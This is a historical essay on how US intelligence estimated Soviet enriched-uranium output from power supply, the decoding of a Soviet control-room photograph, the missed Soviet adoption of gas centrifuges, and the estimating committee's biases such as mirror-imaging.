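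A diffusion plant uses nearly all its electricity to run compressors, which push uranium hexafluoride against porous barriers. The gas loses pressure as it passes through a barrier, so another compressor has to squeeze it again before the next barrier. A molecule containing uranium-235 is less than 1 percent lighter than one containing uranium-238 and on average moves only 0.43 percent faster. Even if every barrier worked perfectly, the gas would have to pass through about 1,670 of them in a row to go from natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235. To do twice as much separative work with the same kind of machinery, a plant has to pump twice as much gas, which takes twice as much electricity.

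### From megawatts to kilograms

The compressors run day and night, so a plant's demand for power stays nearly constant. An analyst who knows that demand in megawatts can calculate the output in three steps:

megawatts × 1,000 × 8,760 hours = kilowatt-hours a year

kilowatt-hours a year ÷ kilowatt-hours per SWU = SWU a year

SWU a year ÷ SWU per kilogram = kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year

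A plant that draws 1,000 megawatts all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If it needs 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a typical figure for an efficient diffusion plant, it produces about 3.5 million SWU. At 200 SWU per kilogram, that is enough for 17.5 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium. A plant with worse barriers or compressors might need 4,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU. It would then produce only 2.2 million SWU, enough for 11 tonnes, but an observer could not tell the difference from its power lines.

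### A photograph of a control room

In the 1950s the CIA had two ways of estimating the power going into the Soviet plants. Its economic analysts estimated how much electricity a region generated and subtracted what ordinary users consumed. As with the krypton-85 estimates, subtraction magnified any mistake. Charles Reeves, who also identified the turbines in the Geneva film, tried to trace the power stations and transmission lines that supplied each atomic site. CIA managers doubted that the two methods, even together, would give reliable figures.

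The Urals were the most important region to estimate correctly and one of the hardest. The Soviets treated the area's electricity supply as secret and censored everything they published about it. The only serious descriptions of the whole network were two intelligence reports written for the German general staff in 1944. Lowenhaupt recalls in *The Decryption of a Picture* that in August 1958 Reeves showed him a photograph from the July issue of *Ogonek*, a Soviet illustrated magazine. It showed the control room of the Urals power system in Sverdlovsk, where a diagram of power stations, substations and the lines between them covered one wall.

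Reeves had controlled the flow of power around Boston from a similar room, and he joked that the diagram contained just what they were looking for. Lowenhaupt took him seriously. Reeves objected that someone had taped over the names and meters and cropped the picture, and that he had never seen a Russian control room. They argued for days, and Reeves won most of the arguments, but they worked out that they needed to know whether the diagram covered the whole of the Urals or only the area around Sverdlovsk, and whether its dots were generators, transformers or switches. If the dots on the substations were transformers, the analysts could estimate the power through each substation directly, but if they were switches, Reeves would have to calculate it from the lines and the power stations at the other end.

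Reeves found a starting point in the lower left corner of the photograph. The Kama hydroelectric station near Perm had 24 small generators, so its panel would be unusually long. A meter in the foreground hid most of this panel, but he recognized the arrangement of its transmission lines from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. According to Soviet publications, two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to South Substation, where they met a line from the South Urals power station. He could name several more panels by following these lines across the photograph.

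Reeves could test these identifications against what a British delegation had seen in 1957. The British had counted eight generators at the South Urals station and five at the Mid-Urals station, and the panels he had matched to them showed eight and five dots. From this match he also learned which dots represented generators. The diagram covered most of the region, with east at the top and south roughly to the right. Three large substations had no city to serve, and Reeves took them to be the ones for the atomic sites at Kyshtym, Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnaya Tura.

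### The missing line

Reeves spent another three months confirming the details and two more working out what they implied. He later estimated that he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returning prisoners, four from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. A short report on a Moscow conference in 1948 set out a plan for expanding power in the Urals. Reeves assumed that most of the expansion was for atomic energy and used the plan as his guide. He also found another copy of the *Ogonek* photograph, cropped slightly higher, from which he inferred that Verkh-Neyvinsk had a 220-kilovolt substation.

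The most important problem concerned the lines from Nizhnaya Tura. According to the Soviet technical press, two 220-kilovolt lines ran south from the power station there to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one line reaching South Substation from the north. Reeves could not locate South Substation to within 20 miles, and he had to consider whether its name was a cover for the substation at the Verkh-Neyvinsk enrichment plant, which would mean he had misread the middle of the diagram.

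A photograph from one of the American camera balloons settled that question by showing that the lines from Kama crossed the area west of Sverdlovsk much farther south than he had expected. South Substation therefore had to be well south of the city, while Verkh-Neyvinsk was to the north.

Reeves found the missing line in a Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals. According to the book, the first line from Nizhnaya Tura to Sverdlovsk was 102 miles long and opened in August 1951. He measured 102 miles along the railroad from Nizhnaya Tura and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk. To check that the match was no coincidence, he measured other lines and compared their lengths with Soviet press reports of the miles of line built each quarter or year, and he could explain all the figures. Two lines ran from Nizhnaya Tura to the enrichment plant, and only one continued to South Substation.

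The CIA later recovered another balloon from the water off Iceland. Its photographs showed that the 220-kilovolt lines bypassed Nizhniy Tagil, a large industrial city on the way. Lowenhaupt took this as proof that the Nizhnaya Tura power station existed only to supply the two atomic sites. In 1955 he could only presume that the station sent power south.

Reeves concluded that three 220-kilovolt lines and seven 110-kilovolt lines supplied the Verkh-Neyvinsk complex. The power a line can carry rises roughly with the square of its voltage, so each 220-kilovolt line could carry about as much as four 110-kilovolt lines. An analyst who missed one 220-kilovolt line would therefore have underestimated the complex's possible supply by about a fifth.

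### One thousand megawatts

In April 1959 Reeves estimated the electricity supply to Verkh-Neyvinsk at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used. He estimated up to 100 megawatts for Nizhnaya Tura and 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, for Kyshtym. The Kyshtym figure helped little in estimating plutonium production, because a reactor's output does not follow its electricity supply.

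Three months later a U-2 photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnaya Tura, but clouds covered Kyshtym. The substations at Verkh-Neyvinsk were much as Reeves had deduced, except for one that the magazine had cropped out. The dots he had been unsure about did represent switches, so he had been right to calculate the power from the lines and generators. After studying the photographs, the CIA concluded that his figure for Verkh-Neyvinsk was about 10 percent too high, which puts the supply at about 910 megawatts.

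This was an impressive result, but American analysts made the check using American photographs and had no Soviet electricity records to compare it with. Aerial photographs show how much power the equipment could deliver, but analysts still have to judge how much the plant is using. If the CIA made the same mistake about Soviet operating practice in both estimates, the two could agree closely and both be wrong.

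Even a perfect reading of the *Ogonek* photograph would have given the power supply for only a short period. The number of generators at one power station showed that the photograph was taken between mid-1957 and July 1958. To estimate cumulative production, the CIA needed to know the power supply for every year since the plants had opened. Reeves and the economic analysts took another year to reconstruct it for 1947 to 1957.

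### How much work the electricity did

The next step, converting electricity use into SWU, was much less certain. In *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, Podvig (2011) reconstructed the capacity of the Soviet plants from Russian technical histories and other sources. His figures suggest that the diffusion machines at Verkh-Neyvinsk used far more electricity per SWU than an analyst would have estimated based on an efficient plant.

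The first part of the plant started up in November 1949 and made about 178 grams of uranium enriched to 75 percent a day, or 65 kilograms a year. According to a history of the site, output was 100 times what the first diffusion plant had produced in 1950 by the time the last one reached full capacity. Podvig uses this and data on the individual machines to estimate a capacity of 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957.

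If the plant was using 910 megawatts around the clock at that time, it consumed about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing this by 0.9 million SWU gives roughly 8,800 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At 200 SWU per kilogram, the plant would have made 4.5 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year. An analyst who had the correct power figure but assumed 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU would have estimated 15.9 tonnes.

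The figure of 8,800 is approximate. Podvig's capacity estimate depends partly on a round number in a plant history, and some of the electricity may have gone to the town, workshops or machines still being tested. But these other uses would have had to consume more than half the supply for the diffusion plant to have used only 4,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU. The Soviets were also improving the machines when the U-2 flew over. According to Podvig, modernization between 1958 and 1962 doubled Verkh-Neyvinsk's capacity to about 1.8 million SWU a year. At that capacity and the same 910 megawatts, the plant would have used about 4,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU.

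Analysts could see power lines and substations from the air, but not barrier performance or compressor losses. Modernization was especially hard for outsiders to detect because it happened inside existing buildings. If better barriers and compressors let the plant do twice as much work with the same power, an analyst watching the transmission lines would have seen no change. The power supply may also have grown during those years, in which case some of the improvement would have been visible from outside.

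Nizhnaya Tura was even easier to misjudge. Until the diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk could enrich uranium to 90 percent by itself, in 1952 or 1953, the Soviets did the final enrichment in an electromagnetic plant at Nizhnaya Tura. Electromagnetic separation bends a beam of uranium ions with a magnet, and its electricity use has no fixed relation to that of a diffusion plant. Applying 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU to Reeves's upper figure of 100 megawatts would have added 1.75 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year to estimated production. When the U-2 photographed the site in 1959, the CIA concluded that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

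### Waste, feed and reactor fuel

Even an analyst who knew the separative work exactly would still have had to decide how many SWU went into each kilogram. This depends mainly on the tails assay (the share of uranium-235 left in the waste). Podvig notes reports of Soviet tails assays between 0.2 and 0.36 percent. With natural uranium as feed, a kilogram of 90-percent uranium takes 227 SWU at the lower assay and about 178 at the higher one. The following table shows what a 1,000-megawatt plant could make in a year, in tonnes of weapon-grade uranium:

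| Electricity per SWU | Tails 0.2 percent | Tails 0.3 percent | Tails 0.36 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 kWh | 15.4 | 18.2 | 19.6 |
| 4,000 kWh | 9.6 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| 8,800 kWh | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

The estimate varies by about 27 percent across each row, depending on the tails assay, and by a factor of 3.5 down each column, depending on the plant's efficiency. Reeves's margin of 15 percent was small by comparison.

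A lower tails assay saves ore but yields less HEU from the same amount of separative work, so a country short of ore has reason to choose one. Analysts who underestimated Soviet ore supplies might therefore have assumed too low a tails assay and underestimated how much HEU the plants could make.

Enriching uranium that had already been through a plutonium reactor, and so contained slightly less uranium-235, had a smaller effect. At Podvig's average tails assay of 0.265 percent, a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 211 SWU from this recycled feed and 203 from natural uranium. An analyst who assumed natural uranium would have overestimated output by about 4 percent.

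Enrichment plants can also make reactor fuel, and the share of their work that goes into it can't be determined from their electricity use. This made little difference in 1961, when the Soviet Union had only a few nuclear submarines. Their first reactors used uranium enriched to about 20 percent. By Podvig's figures, one fuel load for a submarine with two reactors took as much separative work as about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

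The first load of fuel for a 440-megawatt power reactor, a type the Soviet Union began operating in 1972, took about 196,000 separative work units (SWU), enough to make almost a tonne of weapon-grade uranium. The Soviets also began selling enrichment to Western Europe in the 1970s. In Podvig's reconstruction, about a third of all Soviet separative work through the end of 1987 had gone into fuel for power stations, ships and research reactors, including exports. An analyst who assumed that the plants had made only weapon-grade uranium would therefore have overestimated its production by about 50 percent.

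Operators put some of the weapon-grade uranium in certain channels of the plutonium reactors to supplement the natural uranium. Each of the later Soviet reactors used about 32 kilograms of it a year while producing about 500 kilograms of plutonium. This uranium counted toward total production but was not available for weapons, so an analyst counting warheads had to subtract it.

### The totals for 1961 and 1966

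The agencies' figures for HEU in the early 1960s come second-hand from an archive's summary, *The Soviet Nuclear Program*. The agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had probably produced the equivalent of 76 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium-235 by mid-1961 and that the total would reach about 285 tonnes by mid-1966. The summary does not name the estimate it describes, but the dates fit the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program (NIE 11-2-61)* (1961). It gives neither the totals' range of uncertainty nor the efficiency that the agencies assumed.

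The agencies had found two diffusion plants, thought there was probably a third near Lake Baikal, and believed no other large one was operating. Podvig's later history supports this. The third plant, at Angarsk, had begun production in October 1957, and the fourth, at Zaozerniy, did not start until October 1962. So the agencies had not missed a large plant, but they could still have badly misjudged the output of these three.

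If the 76 tonnes had been calculated from a known quantity of electricity, assuming 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, but the plants actually used 4,000, they would have produced only 47.5 tonnes. If the calculation had assumed 4,000 and the plants actually used 2,500, they would have produced nearly 122 tonnes.

The projection for 1966 implied a large expansion. The Soviets would have to make 209 tonnes in five years, almost three times as much as in the previous twelve. That is about 42 tonnes a year, roughly half the American peak. At 200 SWU per kilogram, this would take 8.4 million SWU a year. Diffusion plants would need about 2,400 megawatts of continuous power at 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, or 3,800 megawatts at 4,000. In 1959 Verkh-Neyvinsk used about 910 megawatts.

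Analysts could look for the power stations and lines that such an expansion would need, which Soviet publications sometimes announced years ahead, as they did in 1948. But this method would reveal new enrichment capacity only if the Soviets kept building diffusion plants. According to a study of gas centrifuges released by the National Security Archive (2022), a small centrifuge plant would need only about 3 megawatts, far too little to stand out on a power network like the one in the Urals.

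## The missed switch to gas centrifuges

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, which use a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion machines need for the same work. By the early 1990s it had shut down its last diffusion machines. American officials had questioned one of the centrifuge's developers in 1957, but in 1964 the intelligence agencies still thought the Soviets were unlikely to be producing much uranium-235 with centrifuges.

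### How a centrifuge separates isotopes

A gas centrifuge is a closed cylinder, called a rotor, that spins at very high speed with uranium hexafluoride inside. The spinning presses the gas against the wall. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier and crowd there a little more, so the gas near the axis becomes richer in uranium-235. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is higher at the axis than at the wall by a factor of

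exp[ΔM · v² / (2RT)].

ΔM is the difference in mass between the two kinds of molecule (0.003 kilograms per mole), v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant (8.31 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives a wall speed of 300 meters per second for the best West German machine of 1960. At room temperature, the factor is 1.056 at that speed and 1.13 at 450 meters per second, the speed of an American design from the same period. A perfect diffusion barrier achieves only 1.0043. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 therefore takes about 60 steps at the higher speed, compared with 1,670 steps with perfect diffusion barriers. Heating the rotor unevenly makes the gas circulate along its length, which improves the separation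 further.

A diffusion plant has to recompress its gas before every barrier, whereas a centrifuge rotor spins in a near vacuum and, once up to speed, its motor only has to make up for small losses such as friction. Wilhelm Groth, who led West German work on centrifuges, said in Time's *Atoms at Retail* that centrifuges needed a tenth of the power of diffusion equipment with the same capacity.

The later Soviet machines did better. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia’s Uranium Enrichment Complex*, writes that the switch cut the plants' electricity use to about a tenth while their capacity doubled or tripled. Each SWU therefore came to need 20 to 30 times less electricity. If an efficient diffusion plant uses 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, these ratios give:

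| Process | Kilowatt-hours per SWU | Megawatts for 1 million SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient diffusion plant | 2,500 | 285 |
| Centrifuges, by Groth's ratio | 250 | 29 |
| Soviet centrifuges after the switch | 80–125 | 9–14 |

Modern centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU.

To calculate a centrifuge plant's output from its electricity supply, an analyst would also have had to know which model of centrifuge it was using. According to Time, a centrifuge's separating power rises with the fourth power of its speed, so doubling the speed multiplies the output by 16. A plant could replace its machines with faster ones in the same hall.

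### Zippe's machine

American engineers had tried centrifuges during the war. According to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012), the centrifuge project received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion in 1941. All the work took place under Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia. His machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project gave up on them in 1944. Gaseous diffusion worked, so the Americans had little reason to try centrifuges again.

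A group of German and Soviet scientists under Max Steenbeck continued to work on the gas centrifuge in the Soviet Union. In June 1955 the CIA circulated a report based on an interview with a returned prisoner named Kaiblinger, who had apparently worked on the project at Sinop in the late 1940s. He supplied a diagram of a centrifuge and named Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, as one of its developers. He had seen little progress, and he recalled a German colleague saying that nobody could expect the centrifuge to have industrial uses.

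This information was already out of date. By the early 1950s the group had a short centrifuge that ran reliably. Wellerstein, drawing on research by the historian R. Scott Kemp, describes three main improvements:

- The rotor spun on the tip of a needle, with almost no friction.
- Loose bearings let it settle around its own center of mass, so that it did not vibrate.
- Electromagnetic fields turned it, as in an electric motor.

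None of these required technology that Beams lacked. Wellerstein credits Steenbeck with the ideas and Zippe with putting them into practice, while Bukharin attributes the basic concept to Russian experts in early 1952.

The Soviets let Zippe go in 1956. They did not let him take any notes, but he remembered the design. Early the next year the US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington, where, according to the National Security Archive, he gave a full briefing on the Soviet centrifuge program. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* recounts that at a conference in Amsterdam in 1957 he was astonished at how far behind the West was.

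Between 1958 and 1960 Zippe rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia, where Beams worked. American officials wanted him to become a US citizen and join their secret nuclear program, but he declined. The commission then paid Union Carbide to develop the design. Within 15 months, a team of at most 15 people had learned to make all the parts and connected several centrifuges into a cascade that worked at 80 percent efficiency.

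So the Americans knew that the Soviet design worked and that a small team could copy it. They did not learn from Zippe that the Soviets had built a plant, because the first one opened the year after he left.

Zippe also patented the design in the West. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, considered this plagiarism. In a passage Bukharin quotes, Sinev explains that Soviet officials decided not to protest because a complaint would have hinted that they were working on centrifuges. They wanted the West to think they still relied on diffusion. Secrecy also kept them from patenting the design abroad, which another participant called an enormous economic loss.

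### From pilot plant to full replacement

In October 1955 the Soviet government ordered a pilot plant with 2,435 centrifuges at Verkh-Neyvinsk. It opened in 1957 in the building that had housed the first diffusion plant. Podvig estimates the pilot plant's capacity at 1,500 SWU a year, enough to produce about 7.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

On 22 August 1960 the government ordered a much larger centrifuge plant at the same site. Bukharin writes that the first of its three stages started in 1962 and the last in 1964, while Podvig dates all three to between 1964 and 1966. Podvig cites a report that the plant had 700,000 centrifuges and estimates its capacity at 0.72 million SWU a year, or about 1 SWU per machine.

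By Groth's ratio, the whole plant would have needed only about 20 megawatts. Charles Reeves's 1959 estimate of the site's power supply had a margin of error of 150 megawatts, so the new plant's demand would have been too small to detect. An analyst who noticed the extra 20 megawatts but assumed it powered diffusion machines would have estimated only a tenth of the plant's actual output.

Photographs were not much more help, because the Soviets stacked the later centrifuges in several layers and put many of them in halls that had held diffusion machines. The first centrifuges at Zaozerniy started up in June 1964 in a building officially called the chemical purification plant.

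The four enrichment sites switched at very different times, according to Podvig:

| Site | First industrial centrifuges | End of diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk | 1964 (1962 according to Bukharin) | 1970s |
| Zaozerniy | 1964 | 1990 |
| Tomsk | 1970s | By 1993 |
| Angarsk | 1990 or soon after | By 1993 |

Angarsk came last because it lies in an earthquake zone, and Soviet engineers did not have centrifuges that could withstand earthquakes until the late 1980s.

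### The judgment of 1964

In the CIA's mid-1964 estimate *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, quoted by Bukharin, the agencies argued that the size of the Soviet diffusion complex "tends to indicate" that significant production by centrifuges or other methods was unlikely.

If Bukharin's dates are right, the large plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk was finished or nearly finished by then. If Podvig's are right, its first stage was just starting, and the agencies were almost correct about production at the time, although their judgment would have been out of date within two years.

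Their reasoning was sensible but incomplete. The Soviets were still spending heavily on diffusion, which a government would seem to have little reason to do if it had a method that used a tenth of the electricity. They had modernized Verkh-Neyvinsk, opened the Zaozerniy plant in 1962 and finished installing the machines at Angarsk in 1963.

But the Soviets did much of this after ordering the large centrifuge plant in August 1960. They were paying for both methods at once, with good reason. It takes years to make hundreds of thousands of centrifuges, and nobody knew how long the machines would last. When the Soviets installed a new model on a large scale in the early 1970s, many of the centrifuges failed. Existing diffusion plants could keep producing for the cost of electricity, staff and repairs, so a government that wanted as much enriched uranium as possible would run them until it had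 enough centrifuges to replace them.

The size of the diffusion complex was therefore weak evidence about centrifuges. The Soviets had planned most of it in the 1950s, before they had tested centrifuges on an industrial scale, so it would have been large in 1964 whether or not they were about to switch. Evidence of centrifuge manufacturing would have been more useful. To make 700,000 machines after August 1960, Soviet factories had to make about 450 a day to finish by the end of 1964, or about 300 a day to finish by the end of 1966. Bukharin names three past or present mass producers, in Vladimir, Kovrov and Nizhny Novgorod. None of these was among the closed nuclear cities that the CIA was watching.

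Other American experts took centrifuges seriously at the time, but mainly because they worried that more countries would get the bomb. The United States had opposed a Brazilian attempt to buy West German centrifuges as early as 1954, according to the National Security Archive's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. In April 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff reported that a $17 million centrifuge plant would need only about one megawatt of power. The National Security Archive has published the report.

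The commission's staff also believed that West Germany had the most extensive centrifuge program in the world. In February 1960, Union Carbide's analysts had written that there was no sign anyone had managed to run even two centrifuges connected together. By then, a plant with about 2,400 centrifuges had existed at Verkh-Neyvinsk for more than two years.

In March 1964, a few months before the intelligence estimate, *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964) assessed whether countries without nuclear weapons could make them with centrifuges. Union Carbide estimated that year that an advanced industrial country would need about eight years, or five if it knew something of the American work. The Soviets had had a promising design since about 1952, so by the company's estimate they could have had a working plant by 1960.

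### When the omission began to matter

By September 1969 American analysts were at least considering the possibility that the Soviets were working on centrifuges. The document summarized in *Soviet Nuclear Program* mentions Soviet experiments with them, although the summary describes this as speculative. By then the Soviets had been replacing diffusion machines with centrifuges at Verkh-Neyvinsk for about two years.

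It is unclear when the US government recognized that the Soviets were using centrifuges on an industrial scale. Sinev claimed in 1991 that the Soviets had concealed this for over 30 years, but he was describing Soviet efforts at secrecy and was not in a position to know what American analysts had privately concluded.

One public clue came in 1968, when the Soviet government offered to enrich uranium for foreign customers. It signed its first contract, with France, in 1971 and made the first delivery from Verkh-Neyvinsk in 1973. According to Bukharin, the Soviets had spare capacity because they were adding centrifuges and because they needed less new uranium for weapons. An analyst who knew only that military demand had fallen could have explained the exports without assuming that the Soviets were adding centrifuges.

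Podvig's histories of the four sites make it possible to estimate how the centrifuges' share of capacity grew. For the years between his dates, the figures below assume that the plants changed at a steady rate, so they are approximate:

| Year | Diffusion (million SWU a year) | Centrifuges (million SWU a year) | Centrifuges' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5.4 | 0.7 | About 11 percent |
| 1971 | 7.2 | 5.9 | About 45 percent |
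| 1975 | 6.5 | 8 | About 55 percent |
| 1985 | 3.5 | 18 | About 84 percent |

On Bukharin's earlier dates for Verkh-Neyvinsk, the share in 1965 would be about 15 percent.

Missing the centrifuges had little effect on estimates in the mid-1960s. At 200 SWU per kilogram, a centrifuge capacity of 0.7 million SWU a year would produce 3.5 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium annually, while uncertainty about the efficiency of the diffusion machines at Verkh-Neyvinsk could change the estimate by more than 11 tonnes a year. By 1971 the centrifuges could have produced more than 29 tonnes a year if the Soviets had used them only for weapon-grade uranium.

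By then, estimates based on electricity use could have been wrong even about whether capacity was rising or falling. In 1962 Verkh-Neyvinsk had a capacity of about 1.8 million SWU a year and, if its power supply had not grown since 1959, used about 910 megawatts. In 1971 it had 1.3 million SWU of diffusion capacity and 4.9 million of centrifuge capacity. If the remaining diffusion machines were as efficient as in 1962 and the centrifuges used 250 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the plant needed about 790 megawatts. An analyst who knew both power figures exactly but assumed that the plant still used only diffusion would have concluded that its capacity had fallen by about an eighth, when it had more than tripled.

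According to Podvig, centrifuges did about 70 percent of all Soviet separative work up to 1988, or some 280 million SWU out of 400 million. Most of that work came after the 1969 document.

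## The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee and mirror-imaging

The 1964 judgment about centrifuges appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee prepared these nuclear estimates by combining calculations from photographs and electricity supplies with the stories of defectors and returning Germans. The armed services and the civilian agencies all had to accept the result. A common explanation for the committee's errors is mirror-imaging, the assumption that another country will choose the same methods as one's own. This fits some of the errors, but others came from missing information, and a few may have come from a preference for erring on the safe side.

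### From working group to approved estimate

In July 1949 the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee was responsible for estimates of the Soviet atomic program. On 1 October, a month after the first Soviet test, it produced an extended estimate for the planning staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its successor, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, began as a working group on 21 November 1949, according to a file of its papers that the CIA has released, and became permanent in August 1952. By the end of 1955 it had members from the CIA, the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Joint Chiefs and the FBI. The National Security Agency took part when needed.

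The CIA's member chaired the committee. From September 1955 the chairman was Herbert Scoville, who ran the agency's scientific intelligence office. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission's member was Charles Reichardt, who organized the American engineers at the showing of the Soviet film in Geneva. Scoville had wanted the committee to coordinate intelligence work at the Geneva conference because he was dissatisfied with what the agencies had learned at the previous one, in 1955. He also expected the results to help with the annual estimate, which the committee had to finish that autumn.

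The committee's drafts went to the Intelligence Advisory Committee, which represented the intelligence branches of the same departments. Its members did not always meet to discuss them. In 1951 its secretary circulated drafts with a deadline of a few days and proposed to hold a discussion only if a member asked for one. The approved estimate then went to the president, the members of the National Security Council and the congressional committee on atomic energy.

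A group of expert consultants also reviewed the conclusions of the February 1954 estimate and agreed with them, as the CIA noted on the estimate's opening page. The FBI abstained because the subject lay outside its jurisdiction. By 1961 the United States Intelligence Board was giving final approval. The CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1961-1966* (1961), a broader military estimate, lists the officials who concurred, including the heads of intelligence at the State Department and the three services, the director of the National Security Agency and a representative of the Atomic Energy Commission. The FBI abstained again.

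### Pressure to agree

The members had reason to settle their differences before an estimate reached the president. In January 1951 the Army and Navy members of the Intelligence Advisory Committee objected to the wording of one paragraph in a summary, although the specialists on the nuclear committee agreed on its substance. The secretary withdrew the summary and sent out a new version nine days later.

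The next disagreement, in July 1951, was more serious. The Air Force member of the nuclear committee had reservations about the new estimate, and the Navy member wrote a minority report. On 19 July the Director of Central Intelligence told the committee to reconsider. Four days later it returned with a version that all members accepted. New evidence is unlikely to have settled the matter so quickly. Unless the revised text described the dispute, White House readers would not have known that the Navy had disagreed.

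In 1957 the committee's members disagreed about whether to estimate how the Soviets would divide their warheads among missiles, bombers and other weapons. They already had a figure for the Soviet nuclear material. The State Department, the Air Force and the CIA favored the fullest of four options for the section. The Army and Navy preferred to leave it out, or at most to give illustrative examples. The committee sent the question to its superiors, and a working group kept drafting until October, when it stopped because the agencies were about to change their estimates of Soviet weapons substantially.

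### Ranges, averages and footnotes

The evidence for plutonium was better than the evidence for enriched uranium. In 1954 the agencies gave reactor power as a range, from 900 to 1,200 megawatts, but for uranium-235 they averaged the courses they thought the Soviets might have taken.

An average of this kind can describe a program that nobody would have built. Suppose one course would have given the Soviets 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and another would have given them 500. An estimate of 300 kilograms would be three times the actual amount if they took the first course and 40 percent too low if they took the second. Unlike a range, it also would not show the reader how large the error might be.

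The agencies did not carry this uncertainty into their weapon figures, giving only a single figure for each date. In one example, they calculated that the Soviets could have 12 one-megaton uranium weapons at the end of 1953 and 80 by the middle of 1957. They also gave single figures for plutonium weapons, although their highest figure for reactor power was a third above the lowest. They presented these stockpiles as illustrations, but a busy reader could easily have taken them as forecasts.

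The wording of the estimates caused similar problems. Smith, who had written estimates himself, explains in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that "possible" expressed no judgment about probability, while "probable" meant a chance of about 60 or 65 percent. By that convention, when the agencies called a third diffusion plant near Lake Baikal "probable" in about 1961, they left a 35 to 40 percent chance that it did not exist, although it had been operating since 1957. Readers also could not tell from the word "probable" how much of the plant's possible output the agencies had included in their total for enriched uranium. Smith thought senior readers paid little attention to such qualifications anyway.

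When the members could not agree, an estimate could record the minority's view in a footnote. Smith writes that many estimates had at least one such footnote. A footnote shows the reader that another interpretation exists, which an average conceals, but it is much more useful if it includes figures and reasons.

*The Soviet Nuclear Program* records that the evidence available in about 1961 led to different estimates of plutonium equivalent, but it does not name the agencies that held each view or give the size of the gap. Those details matter because the gap could have been large. The two possible readings of a single reactor at Tomsk differed by 248 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about 39 bombs with as much plutonium as the first Soviet one. Two agencies that agreed on every measurement in the photographs could still have differed by that much if only one of them thought the operators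 reused the cooling water.

### The industrialists' advice

War on the Rocks calls Groves's prediction that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years "a classic case of mirror-imaging". Groves had asked American executives how quickly the Soviets could build the necessary plants. On 21 May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, which had built the Hanford plutonium plant. DuPont had also built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read said the mechanics there were so poor that they let machines pound themselves to pieces. He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like the American one.

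On 1 June four more executives spoke to the Interim Committee, which was planning American nuclear policy for after the war. Three of them gave figures:

| Executive | What the Soviets would have to build | Forecast in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Carpenter, DuPont | A plant like Hanford | At least 4 or 5 years, even with the basic plans | First production reactor probably started in 1948 |
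| George Bucher, Westinghouse | An electromagnetic enrichment plant | At least 3 years, with German help | Plant in use before 1953 |
| James Rafferty, Union Carbide | A diffusion barrier | 5 years | First part of the diffusion plant started up by November 1949 |
| James Rafferty, Union Carbide | A complete diffusion plant | At least 10 years without American knowledge | Plant making 90-percent uranium by 1952 or 1953 |

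The fourth, James White of Tennessee Eastman, doubted that the Soviets could make equipment precise enough for electromagnetic enrichment. His own plant needed special ceramics, vacuum tubes and stainless steels.

Most of these forecasts were too long, but they do not explain Groves's estimate of 20 years. If the Soviets had finished a plant like Hanford four or five years after June 1945, they could have had plutonium by 1949 or 1950. Rafferty was only about half a year too pessimistic about the barrier. His forecast of ten years for the whole plant was the worst in the table, but still only half of Groves's figure. It also assumed the Soviets would have no American knowledge, whereas the agencies concluded in 1954 that espionage had helped the Soviets substantially.

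The executives' reasoning combined two assumptions. Carpenter pointed out that DuPont had needed 10,000 to 15,000 other companies to finish Hanford on time. Assuming that the Soviets would need a similar network of suppliers is mirror-imaging. But Read was describing what DuPont had seen in Moscow, and he based his conclusion on a belief that Soviet workers were much less capable than American ones. That belief is closer to the opposite of mirror-imaging, because it assumes that the two countries differ.

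Copying the American timetable would have given a good forecast. The first American reactor started up on 2 December 1942, and the first American bomb exploded about 31 months later, on 16 July 1945. The Soviets started their first reactor on 25 December 1946 and tested their first bomb 32 months later. The match is this close partly by luck, because the Soviets had stolen designs and the Americans had no one to copy, but the American timetable was still a better guide than the executives' doubts.

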